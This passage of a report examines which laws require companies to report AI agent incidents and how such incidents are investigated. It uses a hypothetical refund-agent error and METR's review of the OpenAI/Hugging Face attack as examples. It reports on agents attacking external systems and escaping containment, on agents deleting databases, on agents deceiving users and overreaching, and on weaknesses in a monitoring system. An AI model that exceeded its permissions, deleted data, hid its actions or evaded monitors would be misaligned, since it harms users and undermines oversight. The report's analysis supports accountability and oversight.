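- **The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** covers nearly any organisation that handles personal data in the EU. If a security failure leads to the loss, alteration or exposure of that data, the organisation in charge of it has 72 hours from becoming aware to tell the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.
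- **The NIS2 Directive** covers mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health, cloud computing and online marketplaces. An incident that causes severe disruption or considerable damage requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.
- **The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** covers financial firms. They must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

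The PocketOS deletion shows how an agent failure could trigger the GDPR's data breach rules without an attacker. Car-rental businesses lost access to their customers' bookings for more than a day. If they had been in the EU, they would probably have had to treat the loss as a personal data breach and assess the risk. PocketOS, which handled the data for them, would have had to tell them about it without undue delay.

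Two US state laws apply only to developers of frontier models, which the laws define by the very large amount of computing used in training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting.

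California law sets a high threshold for reporting. Most categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that the law didn't require a report.

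### Does the refund incident trigger any of these duties?

Suppose the retailer operates in the EU and its model comes from a US developer. Refunds for late orders don't fit any of the stand-alone high-risk categories that Tech Jacks Solutions lists, which include biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

| Rule | Who must report | Does the refund incident trigger it? |
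|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | No. The agent isn't high-risk, and 12 extra refunds aren't serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | No, for the same reasons |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | No. The retailer isn't one, and the harm is too small for the developer to report |
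| GDPR | Organisations in charge of personal data | No. The agent neither exposed nor lost customer data, and the ledger is accurate |
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors | No. Most retailers fall outside those sectors, and the service kept running |
| DORA | Financial firms | No. The retailer isn't one |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Frontier model developers | No. Nobody was at risk of injury, and no catastrophe was likely |

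These laws therefore don't require the retailer to report to a regulator. It still has to contact the 12 customers if it wants the money back, and its contracts with a payment company or insurer may require notice.

Small changes to the facts would change what has to be reported. If the agent had emailed refund confirmations containing names and addresses to the wrong people, the retailer might have had to notify the data protection authority. The 72-hour deadline would run from when the company became aware of the breach, even though the agent had sent the emails nine days earlier. At a bank, thousands of repeated payments could be a major incident under DORA. An agent that wrongly refused people public benefits could come under Article 73, because access to essential services is a high-risk category.

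### Where can a company report voluntarily?

Other companies with payment agents could still learn from the incident. Public databases are the most visible place to report it, but they are poorly suited to this kind of failure.

The AI Incident Database generally requires a public report before it lists a new incident, so the retailer would first have to publish something itself. However, a company can submit an incident that has never appeared elsewhere if it has the same causes, harms and AI system as one already listed. The database calls these incidents variants.

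Related cases are hard to find, however. The database's entry on Amazon's Cost Explorer outage lists three "similar" incidents, chosen by comparing text: an image-labelling error from 2015, a security robot that fell into a fountain, and a chess channel that YouTube's AI banned by mistake. None would help an engineer trying to stop an agent with overly broad permissions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news stories about AI incidents. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) combines the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents into a two-sentence AI-written summary. That may be enough to track press coverage, but it leaves out which control failed in each case.

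Companies that don't want publicity can report confidentially. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs an AI Incident Sharing initiative that gives members anonymised reports. Pustozerova and colleagues note that MITRE's earlier work on incident reports covers AI systems in general, not agents specifically. Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre, such as FS-ISAC in finance, where members exchange warnings and mark how widely each may be shared. These centres mainly deal with security threats, so staff might not think to report an accident to them.

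Voluntary reports usually lack the details needed to find a cause. Ezell and colleagues say that public AI incident databases don't systematically record these details, and that companies tend to leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. An entry titled "AI agent issues duplicate refunds" would not show whether the tool had reported its 12 completed payments. *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, an unsigned collection of case files from AI Investigations, had found no published formal investigation for any of its cases by June 2026, including the Replit database deletion.

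Researchers can also look for incidents without waiting for companies to report them. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, use publicly available information to detect AI systems covertly pursuing goals that nobody intended. This method doesn't rely on a company's goodwill, but it can find only what someone has made public, so it would miss the retailer's quiet accounting error.

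Half a page from the refund team would be more useful to peer companies than a database entry assembled from news stories. The team could describe the timeout, the repeated batch and the fix without identifying a customer.

### Who should investigate the worst cases?

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a process for serious cases of agent misbehaviour in a post titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

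In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and information. METR (2026) rates such incidents on two scales. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness measures the steps it took to hide what it did. The scales could help a company decide which cases deserve an outside investigation. The refund agent would score low on both, since it had permission to issue refunds and did not try to hide the second batch.

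METR's investigators would first establish the scope of the misbehaviour, including which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training. One method is an ablation test, in which researchers train a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Finally, they would judge whether the developer's planned fixes address that cause.

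METR says this could take weeks or months, with a narrower early investigation to give the public the basic facts. The review that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI in August was much closer to the narrow version:

| What METR's proposal calls for | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
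| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, many with parts missing |
| A search for causes in training | Earlier training incidents were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI's premises |

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the review excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's own investigation and repairs. METR never presented its work as more than this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had been explicit that it was not conducting a comprehensive root-cause investigation.

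The main dispute is over who controls investigators' access. A company that controls it can keep the most awkward questions out of an investigation, even if it doesn't edit the report. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They say no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and they call for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

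OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Readers can't verify this because they can't see what was removed. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a member of Congress asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the reviewers' access to any information.

METR's independence is harder to judge. It took no payment from OpenAI for the review, although it used free computing credits. It depends on AI companies for access to their models, which could make it reluctant to criticise them. There is no evidence that this affected its findings. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system after testing it for three weeks. METR has secured commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate incidents,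 so it can afford to work without payment from the companies it reviews.

AI companies have legitimate reasons to limit access to their models and transcripts, since anyone who holds them becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models, and that attackers later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Having investigators work on the company's premises reduces this risk but makes a long investigation harder to arrange.

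A voluntary review is much better than relying only on a company's own account. For example, METR's review corrected the impression that a single agent had attacked Hugging Face. But a review that needs the company's consent can't settle questions that the company has excluded, so the most serious cases probably need an investigator with legal powers. A rule like the one in US aviation could make companies less afraid to cooperate with that investigator. People who sue for damages there can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence.

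### When is disclosure worth the risk?

Companies have a financial reason to stay quiet even when a report would do more good than harm. Suppose 500 companies have a payment tool with the same weakness, and each has a 5% chance this year of a failure that costs $20,000. If 10% of them read the retailer's report and fix their tools in time, the report saves about $50,000 (500 × 0.1 × 0.05 × $20,000). The retailer receives none of these savings but pays for the legal review and may lose customers.

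Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares three ways for the law to deal with harm from agents. Each affects disclosure differently:

- Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but can also make them reluctant to write down what went wrong.
- Immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure makes openness safer, but can leave victims without compensation.
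- No-fault compensation pays victims without anyone having to prove who was to blame. It removes one reason for secrecy, but companies may take less care if they don't pay the costs.

Limited immunity seems most useful for reports of near misses, where there is no victim to compensate. Where someone has suffered a loss, a company could get some protection for its written analysis while the victim keeps the right to claim compensation.

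Disclosure carries legal and political risks. After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Staying silent is also risky, especially when someone else has evidence. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, so OpenAI could not count on keeping its role secret. The retailer has more choice because its duplicate refunds appear only in its own records and those of 12 customers.

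Privacy is easier to protect in a report than in a stored trace, because other companies don't need customers' names or full conversations to understand a failure. An employee may still be identifiable without those details, so the report should describe the employee's work but leave out the job title.

Attackers could learn from a report too. Until the payment tool rejects repeats, a public description would give dishonest customers a reason to look for ways to cause timeouts. The retailer can warn the model's provider and a trusted sector group immediately, then publish after the fix. It can leave out working attack instructions and still describe the fault clearly enough for others to test their own tools. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers may also target the reporting system, which holds details of many companies' unfixed weaknesses. The system's operators should therefore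 restrict access to new reports.
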